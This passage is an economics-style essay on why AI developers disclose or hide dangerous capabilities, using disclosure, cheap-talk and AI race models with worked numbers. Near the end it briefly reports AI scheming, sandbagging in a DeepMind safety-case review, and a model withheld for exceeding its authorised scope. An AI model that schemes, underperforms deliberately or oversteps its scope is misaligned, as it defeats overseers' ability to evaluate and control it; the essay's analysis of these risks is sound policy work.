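A clean result from a good test is some evidence that an AI system is not dangerous. In Bova and colleagues' model, if tests detect danger at a constant rate k per level, the chance that they miss a system d levels above a threshold is e^(−kd). With k = 1 and d = 2, that is 14 percent. If officials thought a system was as likely to be two levels above the threshold as below it, a clean result should lower their estimate that it is above the threshold from 50 to 12 percent. With tests half as sensitive, the chance of a miss is 37 percent, and the estimate falls only to 27 percent.

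Developers can also choose which results to show. Milgrom's proof requires that the buyer can check the claim "I have reported everything I know", which he describes as an extreme form of verification. He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the evidence. In one equilibrium, the seller then reports the most favorable items, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst of those. A developer that runs 200 tests and gives officials a summary of ten has an incentive to pick the ten most reassuring.

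### When the developer may not know

Officials often can't tell whether a silent developer has bad results or no results. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye tried to explain why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. In his model, as Smith presents it, the manager sometimes knows nothing and can't prove it, so investors can't distinguish that manager from one who is hiding bad news. Jung and Kwon developed the model further in 1988.

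In the model, developers stay silent when their safety score is below an exact threshold. Each developer's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest). With probability p, a developer has tested its AI model and so knows its score. As before, a developer that knows its score can prove it. The government treats a silent developer according to the score it expects such a developer to have.

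Suppose developers with scores below t stay silent. The silent group then consists of untested developers, who make up a share 1 − p of all developers and average 1/2, and developers with bad results, who make up a share pt and average t/2. The expected score of a silent developer is

[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

A developer with a score of exactly t must do equally well by disclosing and by staying silent, so this expression must equal t. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

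t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

The share of developers that stay silent, (1 − p) + pt, simplifies to √(1 − p).

| Chance that a developer has tested (p) | Threshold (t) | Share of developers silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half of developers test, one with a score of 0.2 can stay silent and the government will treat it as a 0.41. The government also gives 0.41 to honest developers that haven't tested, although their true average is 0.5. As testing becomes more common, the government rates silent developers lower, and fewer dangerous ones can hide among them. But unraveling is never complete while the government has any doubt about whether a silent developer has tested. Even if 99 percent of developers test, a tenth of all developers stay silent, and nine in ten of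 those are withholding a low score.

Smith shows that when values follow a normal distribution, the share of firms that disclose doesn't depend on the average value or on how widely values vary. If AI systems become more dangerous across the board and everyone knows it, Smith's model predicts that the share of firms staying silent won't rise. A rise would suggest that officials have become less sure which firms are testing.

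### Choosing not to test

A developer that doesn't test for a dangerous capability has a plausible reason to stay silent, and it can even say truthfully that it has no evidence of danger. Whether it benefits from not testing depends on what it would have to do if a test found the capability.

When p is 50 percent, a developer that may keep bad results to itself should test if testing costs less than 0.17. Without testing, it gets 0.41. If it tests, it can disclose a score above 0.41 and conceal a lower one, which gives it 0.59 on average.

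Now suppose a law compels developers to report every result but doesn't compel them to test. A developer that tests gets its own score, which averages 0.5, and one that doesn't test also gets 0.5, because the government knows that a silent developer has no result to report. Testing now brings no gain, so even a small cost would deter it. If a score below 0.2 also blocks the release, and the developer loses a further 0.3 when that happens, testing lowers its average to 0.44. A duty to report without a duty to test could therefore leave the government knowing less than it did before.

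This picture is simplified, because a real developer has other reasons to test. For example, it would rather discover a dangerous capability in its own laboratory than on a customer's network. Its engineers will also notice some capabilities without a formal evaluation. But it can easily neglect the most severe tests, which are the hardest to build, and still claim to test extensively. In Bova and colleagues' formula, the detection rate for an untested range is zero, so a model could go far beyond the threshold without any record of it. They identify competition between labs and uncertainty about how capabilities will develop as the two main causes of weak testing.

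When a government runs its own tests, a developer can less easily claim ignorance, because officials know that results exist. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, found in a model of a firm facing investors with their own information that public information can increase voluntary disclosure rather than replace it. Whether government testing would have the same effect on AI developers is an open question.

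### When disclosure is costly

A developer can also stay silent when everyone knows it has its results. Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 added a cost of disclosure, which might be the price of verification or the value of what competitors learn. In Smith's version, firms with values below a threshold T stay silent. At the threshold, a firm's value minus the cost c equals the average value of the silent firms. If safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is T/2, so T - c = T/2 and T = 2c.

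If c is 0.1, developers with scores below 0.2 stay silent, and the government treats each of them as if it scored 0.1. Disclosing would leave a developer that scores 0.15 with only 0.05, so it prefers the 0.1 it gets by staying silent. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses, and the government can't use silence to tell the safest developer from the most dangerous.

Developers would do better, on average, if they could all commit never to disclose. When c is 0.1, four fifths of them give up that much to disclose, and the average payoff across all developers falls from 0.5 to 0.42. The public might do worse under such a commitment, because it would lose the lead time that disclosure provides.

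If officials doubt that a silent developer has tested, they can ask for proof of testing. If the developer is silent because disclosure would hurt it, they need to reduce that harm, for example by keeping the report from competitors. Smith suggests that the second explanation is likelier when managers clearly have the information, as when companies black out parts of contracts that they must file with the US securities regulator. The large AI developers run extensive tests and say so, so this explanation mostly fits their silence about well-known dangers. For new dangers, officials have more reason to doubt that anyone has tested for them.

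Both models probably predict too much silence. Managers often volunteer bad news, and Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that standard disclosure models can't explain how often this happens. Companies benefit from a reputation for candor and may face lawsuits if they withhold bad news, and both reasons to disclose also apply to AI developers.

### Audiences that are not suspicious enough

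Unraveling also requires an audience that assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory with a game much like the five-developer example. A sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing, and a receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. In theory, the sender should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and the receiver should guess 1 whenever the sender is silent.

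The senders instead revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld was closely related to their expectations of how receivers would react, which were correct on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

In the five-developer example, if the government treats a silent developer as average, at level 3, the developers at levels 4 and 5 stay silent. Their true average is 4.5, so the delay is on average a month and a half too short. A government that assumes level 4 does better, but the most dangerous developer still gains a month by staying silent.

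Officials are professionals with more at stake than players in an experiment, and they can take advice. But they get little of the feedback that made receivers more sceptical. They may learn what a silent developer knew only after a leak or an attack, and in many cases they will never learn it.

Officials also can't suspect a developer of hiding a danger they haven't thought of. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a monopolist whose product may have harmful effects that only some consumers know to be possible. The firm is less likely to disclose when more consumers are unaware. If nobody in government has considered that a model could break into defended networks unaided, a developer's silence won't worry anyone there. Unraveling is therefore least likely when a capability is wholly new, which is also when a warning could be most valuable.

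One developer's warning changes this for the others. Once officials know that the capability is possible, they will ask every similar company about it and notice who doesn't answer. This became a practical concern for AI companies in 2026, as they disclosed incidents one after another. If a developer planned to benefit quietly from a rival's warning, its silence may now count against it. This is one way it could suffer the loss g from the previous section, the penalty for letting a rival warn first.

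### Good news for investors, bad news for regulators

In all these models, the seller knows which facts the audience will like. A dangerous capability is unusual because it is good news to investors, who see a powerful product, and bad news to regulators, who see a threat. A public announcement reaches both, so what an outsider should infer from silence depends on which audience matters more to the developer.

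Suppose a developer gains 3 for each level of capability that investors believe it has and loses 1 for each level that regulators believe it has. The level-5 developer gains most from revealing its level, which it can prove by demonstration, so it discloses first. The others follow in descending order, as with the apples, until silence implies a level-1 model, the weakest.

If regulators are stricter and each level of apparent capability lowers a developer's payoff by 5, every developer wants to look weak. A developer can prove only that its model has at least a certain level of capability, and no developer gains from proving that, so all five stay silent and regulators learn nothing from their silence. If developers could prove weakness, the level-1 developer would do so first, and regulators would come to treat silence as a sign of danger.

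Regulators may also tolerate moderate capabilities and react only to extreme ones. Suppose each capability level adds 2 to the developer's payoff from investors. Suppose also that regulators block a release if they think the model is more than 60 percent likely to be at level 5, and that a block reduces the developer's payoff by 9. The table shows one equilibrium when developers can either prove their exact level or say nothing.

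| Level | Payoff if disclosed | Payoff if silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.3 | Silent |
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 | Silent |
| 3 | 6 | 5.3 | Disclose |
| 4 | 8 | 5.3 | Disclose |
| 5 | 1 | 5.3 | Silent |

A silent developer may have a weak model or a very dangerous one. Investors value silent developers at 5.3, based on their average level of 2.67. Regulators think there is a one in three chance that a silent developer is at level 5, which isn't enough for them to act. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which firms also disclose only moderate values, because extreme good news would provoke somebody to harm them. If officials couldn't tell that results were missing, the level-5 developer would get 8 instead of 5.3 by publishing only results that show level 4.

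Competitors also see what a firm discloses. *Simultaneous Signaling to the Capital and Product Markets*, a 1987 working paper by Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, examines firms that signal to investors and competitors at once. Darrough and Stoughton's 1990 model, which Smith summarizes, has an established firm with one potential competitor. Disclosing good news raises the firm's value to investors but may also attract the competitor. If the competitor will probably enter anyway, the firm has little to lose by disclosing, and the usual unraveling follows. If the competitor is hesitating, the news could persuade it to enter, so the firm may say nothing.

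Suppose an AI developer gains 5 with investors by announcing a capability, but loses 8 if the announcement prompts a rival to pursue the capability when it otherwise wouldn't have. If the rival will pursue it anyway with probability q, the expected loss is 8(1 − q), and the developer should announce if q is above 37.5 percent. In a crowded race where everybody is already looking for the capability, a strong developer will announce it, so rivals can take silence as a sign of weakness. When nobody else is sure the capability is achievable, strong and weak developers both keep quiet, so rivals learn little from silence.

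Rivals learn more from silence when a developer that used to publish suddenly stops, just as Soviet physicists learned from the disappearance of uranium fission papers from American journals. A developer that wants its silence to reveal nothing has to withhold its dull results too, and start doing so before it finds anything.

### Separating the audiences

A confidential channel lets the developer tell the government about a capability without telling investors or rivals. Suppose publishing would gain the developer 5 from investors and a first-mover premium of 3, but lose it 8 through rivals and 2 through regulation. The total is −2, so the developer stays silent. A confidential report gives up the 5 from investors but avoids the loss of 8, which leaves 3 − 2 = 1, so the developer reports.

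Without the premium, the confidential report would have a payoff of −2 and the developer would again stay silent. Confidentiality avoids the loss from informing rivals, but it also removes the chance to impress investors, which is often why a company discloses a dangerous capability at all. If rivals already have the capability, so that informing them reduces the developer's payoff by only 1, publishing has a payoff of 5 and the developer will prefer it to a confidential report. Confidential channels are therefore most useful when the developer is ahead and the government offers something in return.

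Confidentiality also keeps information from attackers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure, and split it if they choose the same place. On average, the defender gets three quarters of the treasure if an adviser tells only the defender where it is, but half if the adviser tells both, which is no better than if neither knew.

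Their paper also includes an example in which unraveling does harm. An attacker faces a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without further information, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender gets a payoff of 2. The example then adds an adviser that wants to help the defender and can publish proof of the defender's type. When the defender is strong, the adviser publishes proof, which deters the attacker and raises the defender's payoff to 3. But the attacker then infers that any defender without such proof is weak, and launches a major attack that leaves the weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The adviser could avoid this by committing in advance to publish nothing, but without that commitment it will always want to publish proof when the defender is strong.

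Something similar could happen after a warning about an AI model that breaks into networks. If power companies announce that they have fixed their systems, attackers can work out which ones haven't. A government that receives a confidential report may therefore need to keep its defensive work confidential too, at least until most companies have made the fixes.

Even a private channel can backfire if attackers know it exists. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' examples, an adviser can privately tell the defender the true state of the world. The attacker expects this and changes its plans, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. Mattsson and colleagues constructed this game to show that such a case is possible, not that it is common. In the treasure hunt, however, the defender gains from private advice even though the attacker knows about the adviser.

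## When a warning is believed

A confidential report gives the government lead time only if officials believe it. A demonstration can prove that a model can break into networks, but not how soon attackers will have the same capability or how much damage they would do. Officials need those estimates to decide how much to spend on defence. On these points a warning is cheap talk, a statement that has no direct penalty for the speaker and that the audience can't check.

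### How much cheap talk can convey

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled a player who knows a fact and sends a message about it to another player, who then chooses an action that affects both. If both players want the same action, the message can be exact. The more their preferences differ, the vaguer the message has to be, and beyond a certain point the listener learns nothing.

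Suppose the danger from a model is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the government wants its response to match the danger. The developer wants a response 0.1 stronger than that, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals more than itself. The government can't trust an exact figure, because if it did, a developer facing a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. In the most informative equilibrium, the developer sends one of two messages, in effect "low" or "high". It sends "low" if the danger is below 0.3, and the government responds at 0.15, the average for that range. Otherwise it sends "high", and the government responds at 0.65. The cutoff is 0.3 because a developer facing that danger wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the developer wanted a response at least 0.25 stronger than the danger justified,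 the government could learn nothing from its messages.

This developer's reassurances are more precise than its warnings. "High" covers everything from a moderate danger to a catastrophe, so the government responds too weakly to the worst cases. If the developer instead wants a response 0.1 weaker than the danger justifies, the boundary moves to 0.7 and the government responds to "high" with 0.85. A company that dislikes regulation is therefore more believable when it warns than one that would profit from alarm. Much of the argument about AI developers' warnings is about which of these descriptions fits them.

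### How bluffing discounts an honest warning

Suppose officials think a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and an honest developer warns them about 90 percent of dangerous models and, through error or caution, 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the 200 dangerous ones would lead to 180 warnings and the 800 safe ones to 80. Since 180 of the 260 warnings would be about dangerous models, a warning should raise the officials' estimate to 69 percent.

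If half of all developers would warn whatever their tests showed, the dangerous models would lead to 190 warnings and the safe ones to 440. A warning would then raise officials' belief that the model is dangerous to only 190 in 630, or about 30 percent. Because officials can't tell which developers are honest, they would believe an honest developer's warning no more than any other.

| Share of developers that would warn regardless | Belief after a warning |
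|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 25% | 42% |
| 50% | 30% |
| All | 20% |

A small amount of bluffing can stop officials from acting on warnings. If they act only when danger is more likely than not, it is enough for about one developer in seven to bluff. But a developer's motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount its warning, not to ignore it. Even if half of developers bluff, officials who receive a warning should consider the danger one and a half times as likely as they had thought before.

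Additional warnings make the claim more credible if they are independent. If half of developers are bluffing, a second developer's warning would raise belief from 30 to 43 percent, and a third would raise it to 56 percent. But rivals sell similar products and run similar tests, so they may share a motive to exaggerate and make the same mistakes. Confirmation is stronger evidence when it comes from a company that would prefer the warning to be false.

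### The charge of hype

In April 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, the Indian business newspaper Mint set out the usual reasons to doubt such a warning. Anthropic "built the model, ran the tests" and stood to gain if people thought the system brilliant. In 2019 OpenAI had also declared its GPT-2 language model too dangerous to release, then released it later that year, and far more powerful models have followed without catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was OpenAI's research director at the time and had argued that the world needed time to prepare.

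Others think the warnings are exaggerated, whatever the motive. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) places them in a history of "technopanics", intense public, political and academic reactions to new technologies. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, accepted that some caution was warranted but thought the warnings were "becoming a panic". President Trump called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax".

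These critics' statements are cheap talk too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, so Huang's reassurance should be discounted for the same reason as Anthropic's alarm. A forecast of extinction is also a much larger claim than a report that a model can find software flaws, so evidence against the forecast is only weak evidence against the report.

Mint itself concluded that the Mythos warning might be right. Anthropic made the specific and grave claim that the model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Google joined Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, even though it competes with Anthropic and would benefit if the warning looked inflated. Google's participation is useful but inconclusive evidence. Anthropic was covering the first $100 million of the programme's costs, so even a company with only mild suspicions about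 its own software would have had good reason to join.

### The charges of capture and of slowing a competitor

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In October 2025 Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of seeking it by spreading fear, and blamed the company for state laws that he thought were harming start-ups. The suspicion makes economic sense, because a reporting system that costs $5 million a year is trivial for a company with revenue of $30 billion but takes a tenth of the revenue of a company with $50 million.

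Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exemptions for small companies, and pointed to the California law SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This is a good answer for start-ups but a weaker one for companies that publish their models for anyone to download, since rules on controlling access could end their business whatever their size. Mint argued that open-source labs, particularly in China, tend to care less about safety. That could be a sound reason for strict rules, but a company that sells access to a closed model would also want regulators to believe it.

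Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* makes almost the opposite accusation, that the idea of an all-powerful AI spurs countries to compete for it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. If so, alarm protects developers from rules. A company could want both public money and rules that it helped to write, but officials should check what it requests when it gives a particular warning, because a request for subsidies suggests a different bias from a request for inspections.

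The third suspicion is that a developer warns to slow a competitor. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he set up his own AI company the same month. A company that had barely started would have lost little from the pause and gained half a year on the leaders. But many of the letter's other signatories were academics with no company to protect, so Musk's commercial interest is weak evidence about whether the letter was right.

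A developer can partly answer doubts about its warning by offering to stop too. CBS News reports that Amodei called for the industry to slow down and accept external evaluation, and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, endorsed the idea. Neither was asking the other to stop alone. But a general slowdown would keep companies in their current order, which favors the leader and gives those further back reason to be wary.

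Some opponents of a slowdown don't dispute the danger. "We can't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), arguing that China wouldn't. More proof of danger wouldn't answer that objection. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports this position with a formal model of a race in which the loser gets almost nothing. In the model, even a limited disaster that convinces everybody of the danger barely reduces the pressure to deploy first, and it may increase that pressure if players rate their own prospects above their rivals'. The disaster slows the race only if it is bad enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm.

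### Early warnings between rival labs

A warning from one lab to another is especially suspect because both know the sender would benefit if its rival slowed down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines this case with two labs, each with a private early warning system that gives it evidence about an approaching danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

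The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Labs that fear losing their position in the race set too high a risk threshold for acting, so even a compelling warning fails to bring about joint safety work.

To see how such a trap can arise, suppose a safety project lowers the payoff of the lab that runs it by 10 and, if the danger is real, prevents a loss of 50 for each of the two labs. A lab that runs a project alone also loses 30 by falling behind, and its rival gains 10. Let r be the probability that the danger is real.

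- If the rival is running a project, a lab gains 50r by joining in, and gives up 10 in costs and the 10 it would get by pulling ahead. It should join if r is above 40 percent.
- If the rival is not, a lab gains 50r and gives up 10 + 30. It should act alone only if r is above 80 percent.

Two labs that are already running projects will therefore continue until the risk, r, falls below 40 percent, while two that are racing won't start until it passes 80 percent. Both thresholds are too high, because each project saves the pair 100r and costs 10, so it is worth running whenever r is above 10 percent.

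An honest warning raises r to 69 percent, which is between the thresholds. Each lab should then act if it is more than 27 percent sure that the other will. If the labs discount the warning to 30 percent, neither should act, however much it trusts the other. Doubt about the evidence can prevent cooperation even between labs that would keep an agreement. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) quotes a different model of racing firms, which has a similar middle range. In that model, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

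The second result in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* is that a lab can undermine trust in the evidence labs share by selecting evidence that makes a warning look more severe. Suppose each test gives an alarming result for 60 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, and the prior chance of danger is 20 percent. One alarming result from a test chosen in advance raises a rival's belief that the model is dangerous to 60 percent. But if the lab ran ten independent tests and showed only the worst result, a safe model would produce at least one alarming result 65 percent of the time, and the rival's belief should rise only to 28 percent. A rival that doesn't know how many tests the lab ran has to allow for this possibility, so a lab that ran only one test also loses credibility. Registering the tests with a third party before running them would remove the doubt.

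In the same model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. A plausible reason is that the lab risks being caught if it exaggerates. If a lab gains 5 points when its rival believes an exaggeration and loses 20 when the rival discovers it, exaggerating benefits the lab on average only while the chance of discovery is below 20 percent.

A warning from a developer that is far ahead would give everyone the most lead time, but it is also the hardest for rivals to check. By the time they can check it, they nearly have the capability themselves and much of the lead time has gone. The developer could let rivals examine its model, but that might teach them how to match it.

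*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* also examines how well current warning systems resist gaming. It offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and scheming is when an AI system secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A common scoring method would at least make it harder for a lab to invent its own scale of severity, though the score would still depend on the evidence the lab supplies.

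### Giving up revenue

A developer can make its warning more believable by doing something that a bluffer wouldn't find worthwhile, which economists call a costly signal. Rosenstock argues that a company's declarations of ethical commitment signal its intentions only if companies that make them reliably behave accordingly. A company can send an undemanding signal without changing its behaviour much, but a demanding one may be incompatible with staying competitive.

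Suppose a developer gains 6 from being believed and loses 2 for each month it withholds a safe model from sale. It loses only 1 a month by withholding a dangerous model, because selling that model would bring lawsuits and angry customers. A developer bluffing about a safe model would lose by withholding it for four months (6 − 8 = −2), but a developer with a dangerous model would gain (6 − 4 = 2). A government can therefore tell them apart by whether they withhold their models for four months. If both lost the same amount per month and gained the same from being believed, no withholding period would distinguish them.

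Real signals rarely separate honest developers from bluffers so cleanly, but they can still help. In the Bayesian example with half of developers bluffing, suppose that every honest developer that warns also withholds its model, but only a tenth of bluffers do. Officials who see both a warning and a withheld model should put the probability of danger at 56 percent, compared with 30 percent after a warning alone.

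OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks like such a signal. Its head of safety systems told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. The company gave up whatever it would have earned from the release. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, and outsiders can't tell how much revenue OpenAI lost. It had even less to lose when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, because it had no commercial product then.

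A restricted release can also be profitable. Mint reports that, after the first $100 million, Anthropic planned to charge the companies in its early-access programme five times as much for Mythos as for its predecessor, Opus. At that price, Anthropic would earn the same revenue by selling them a fifth of what it would have sold to the whole market at the old price. Scarcity may also add to the model's prestige. Officials should therefore consider what a developer gave up on balance, taking into account what it charged the customers it kept, before treating limited access as proof of sincerity.

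Costly signals have another weakness, which Rosenstock lists among the questions for a theory of AI signalling. Once companies know that a signal earns a reward, they may learn to produce it without the behaviour it is supposed to indicate. If officials came to trust any developer that postponed a release by six weeks, companies would start announcing release dates six weeks before the ones they actually planned, then postponing to the planned dates.

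### Evidence that outsiders can reproduce

A developer can often back a warning about hacking with evidence. It can send a software company the flaw its model found, along with a program that exploits it, and the company's engineers can confirm the flaw without trusting the developer. If publishing the details would help attackers, the developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file containing them. After the company fixes the flaw, the developer can release the file, and anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the developer had it when the hash was published.

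This proves that the flaw exists and when the developer knew about it, but not that the model found it without expert help or could do so again at a price attackers would pay. To establish those things, outsiders need to run the model themselves and count its failures as well as its successes.

Biological capabilities are harder to demonstrate. A full demonstration could require making a dangerous organism, and publishing the model's instructions could help someone else make one. A few reviewers with security clearance could repeat part of the test in private, but everyone else would have to trust their findings.

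Failed attempts still prove much less than successful ones, even when outsiders make many of them. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the result shows with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about one in 1,000, which may not be reassuring if attackers could run the model a million times. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) studies this limit for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It concludes that below a certain failure rate no benchmark of feasible size can certify safety, and recommends reporting every result next to the claim it supports. Officials could ask for the same in a warning, because "the model broke into this simulated network in three of ten attempts" is much easier to check than "the model is a threat to critical infrastructure".

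### Testing by a government institute

A government institute can examine a model that rivals aren't allowed to see, and it doesn't earn more if the model looks impressive. It can therefore check a developer's claims when the developer is too far ahead for rivals to do so. The UK's AI Security Institute already runs such tests, including the simulated network attack that two OpenAI models completed.

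Suppose a discounted warning has raised officials' belief that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to 30 percent, and the institute then tries to reproduce the result. It succeeds with 70 percent of dangerous models and wrongly reports success with 5 percent of safe ones. Success raises the belief to 86 percent, higher than an honest developer's word alone could achieve. Failure lowers it to 12 percent, below where it started. The institute would fail to reproduce three in ten true warnings, leaving the developer with less credibility than if it hadn't asked for a test. An institute with too little time or skill can therefore do harm by failing to confirm a warning.

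The developer also influences what the institute sees. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers control the scope of outside evaluations and the framing of the reports, and that reviewers are too lenient about it. Standing access, like that of embedded evaluators, would weaken that control.

Access to the developer's written argument is useful but not enough, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) illustrates. Google DeepMind had argued from test results that its model lacked the situational awareness and stealth needed for scheming. The outside reviewers wrote three counter-cases, each attacking a part of the argument that the rest depended on. In one, they objected that the tests of awareness were too narrow and that DeepMind hadn't shown that the model wasn't sandbagging,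 or deliberately underperforming. They added that when a model's inner workings are hidden, behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. Officials could test a warning the same way, by asking a separate team to make the best case that the developer is exaggerating.

A government isn't a neutral judge either. Mint points out that the United States has long kept software flaws secret, including flaws in American products, so that it can use them against adversaries, and that fixing them would disable some of its cyber-weapons. The Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label that a judge temporarily blocked. An institute that answers to such a government may face pressure to play down a capability, or to keep quiet about it while the security services use it. A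 rival state would have little reason to believe the institute's findings in any case. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses signalling games to analyse the related problem of how a state could convince another that it wouldn't exploit a decisive lead. Companies under the same government would find a result more convincing if institutes in two or more countries agreed on it, provided each had run the model itself.

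## How knowing a rival's capability changes the risks developers take

If officials believe a confidential report, they will act on it, and competitors may then find out what capability the developer has. A rival that learns it is far behind might take more care, since skipping safety work wouldn't win it the race, while one that is only just behind might skip that work to get ahead.

### Racing to the precipice

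*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

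A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, with μ = 2 and e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions that differ in what the teams know.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, both teams choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. Winning is worth s, so the team gains εs/2. But it also loses ε/2, because half the time it would have won anyway and now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Since s is at most 1, the gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

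If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses s = x/2, which leaves it with a score of x/2. Cutting safety by ε would let it beat rivals up to 2ε more capable, adding ε to its chance of winning, for a gain of εx/2. But it already wins with probability x/2, so the extra danger causes an equal loss, and it has no reason to change. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33 percent.

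If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level, s, depends on the capability gap between them, Δ. The weaker team can win only by setting its own safety level below s minus Δ. When enmity is 1, it gets nothing if it loses, so it will do this whenever s is greater than Δ. The leader therefore sets s equal to Δ, or to 1 if the gap is greater than 1. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead accepts a 90 percent risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 42 percent.

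| Risk of disaster with two teams | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 2, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 2, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **μ = 0.5, e = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The difference between 33 and 42 percent arises because a leader can't be more than completely safe. A leader with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2 when it can't see its rival's capability, and x minus the rival's capability when it can. The rival is equally likely to be anywhere below x, so openness makes the leader more careful half the time and less careful half the time. But the maximum limits how much care openness can add when the leader is far ahead, and nothing similar limits how much it can remove when the teams are close.

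In the bottom row, openness is safer than private knowledge. A team with low enmity benefits somewhat from a rival's safe victory, so it more readily decides not to compete when it can see the gap in capability. With μ at 0.5, the leader is also rarely so far ahead that the limit on safety matters.

More competitors usually increase the risk. With three teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the risks become 33, 50 and 53 percent. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

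In this game-theory model, the race is always safest when developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that state, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. A developer that has watched its AI system break into a network is no longer close to it. The model also has no attackers and no power companies fixing their systems, so it covers only how information affects the race, not the value of giving defenders lead time.

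### When a small lead decides the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the better score wins even if the difference is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They consider two states developing a dangerous military technology, and each state's performance, k, is again its capability minus its safety. The first state wins with probability

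exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a lead determines who wins. If m is 0, each developer is equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

When two developers with maximum enmity know they are equally capable, each wins half the time, and the best choice of safety is 2/m, up to a limit of 1. The table compares this with a race in which one developer is known to be ahead by 1, the most a developer could gain by dropping all its precautions.

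| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster if equal | Risk if one is ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| 6 | 65% | 67% | 19% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% | 14% |

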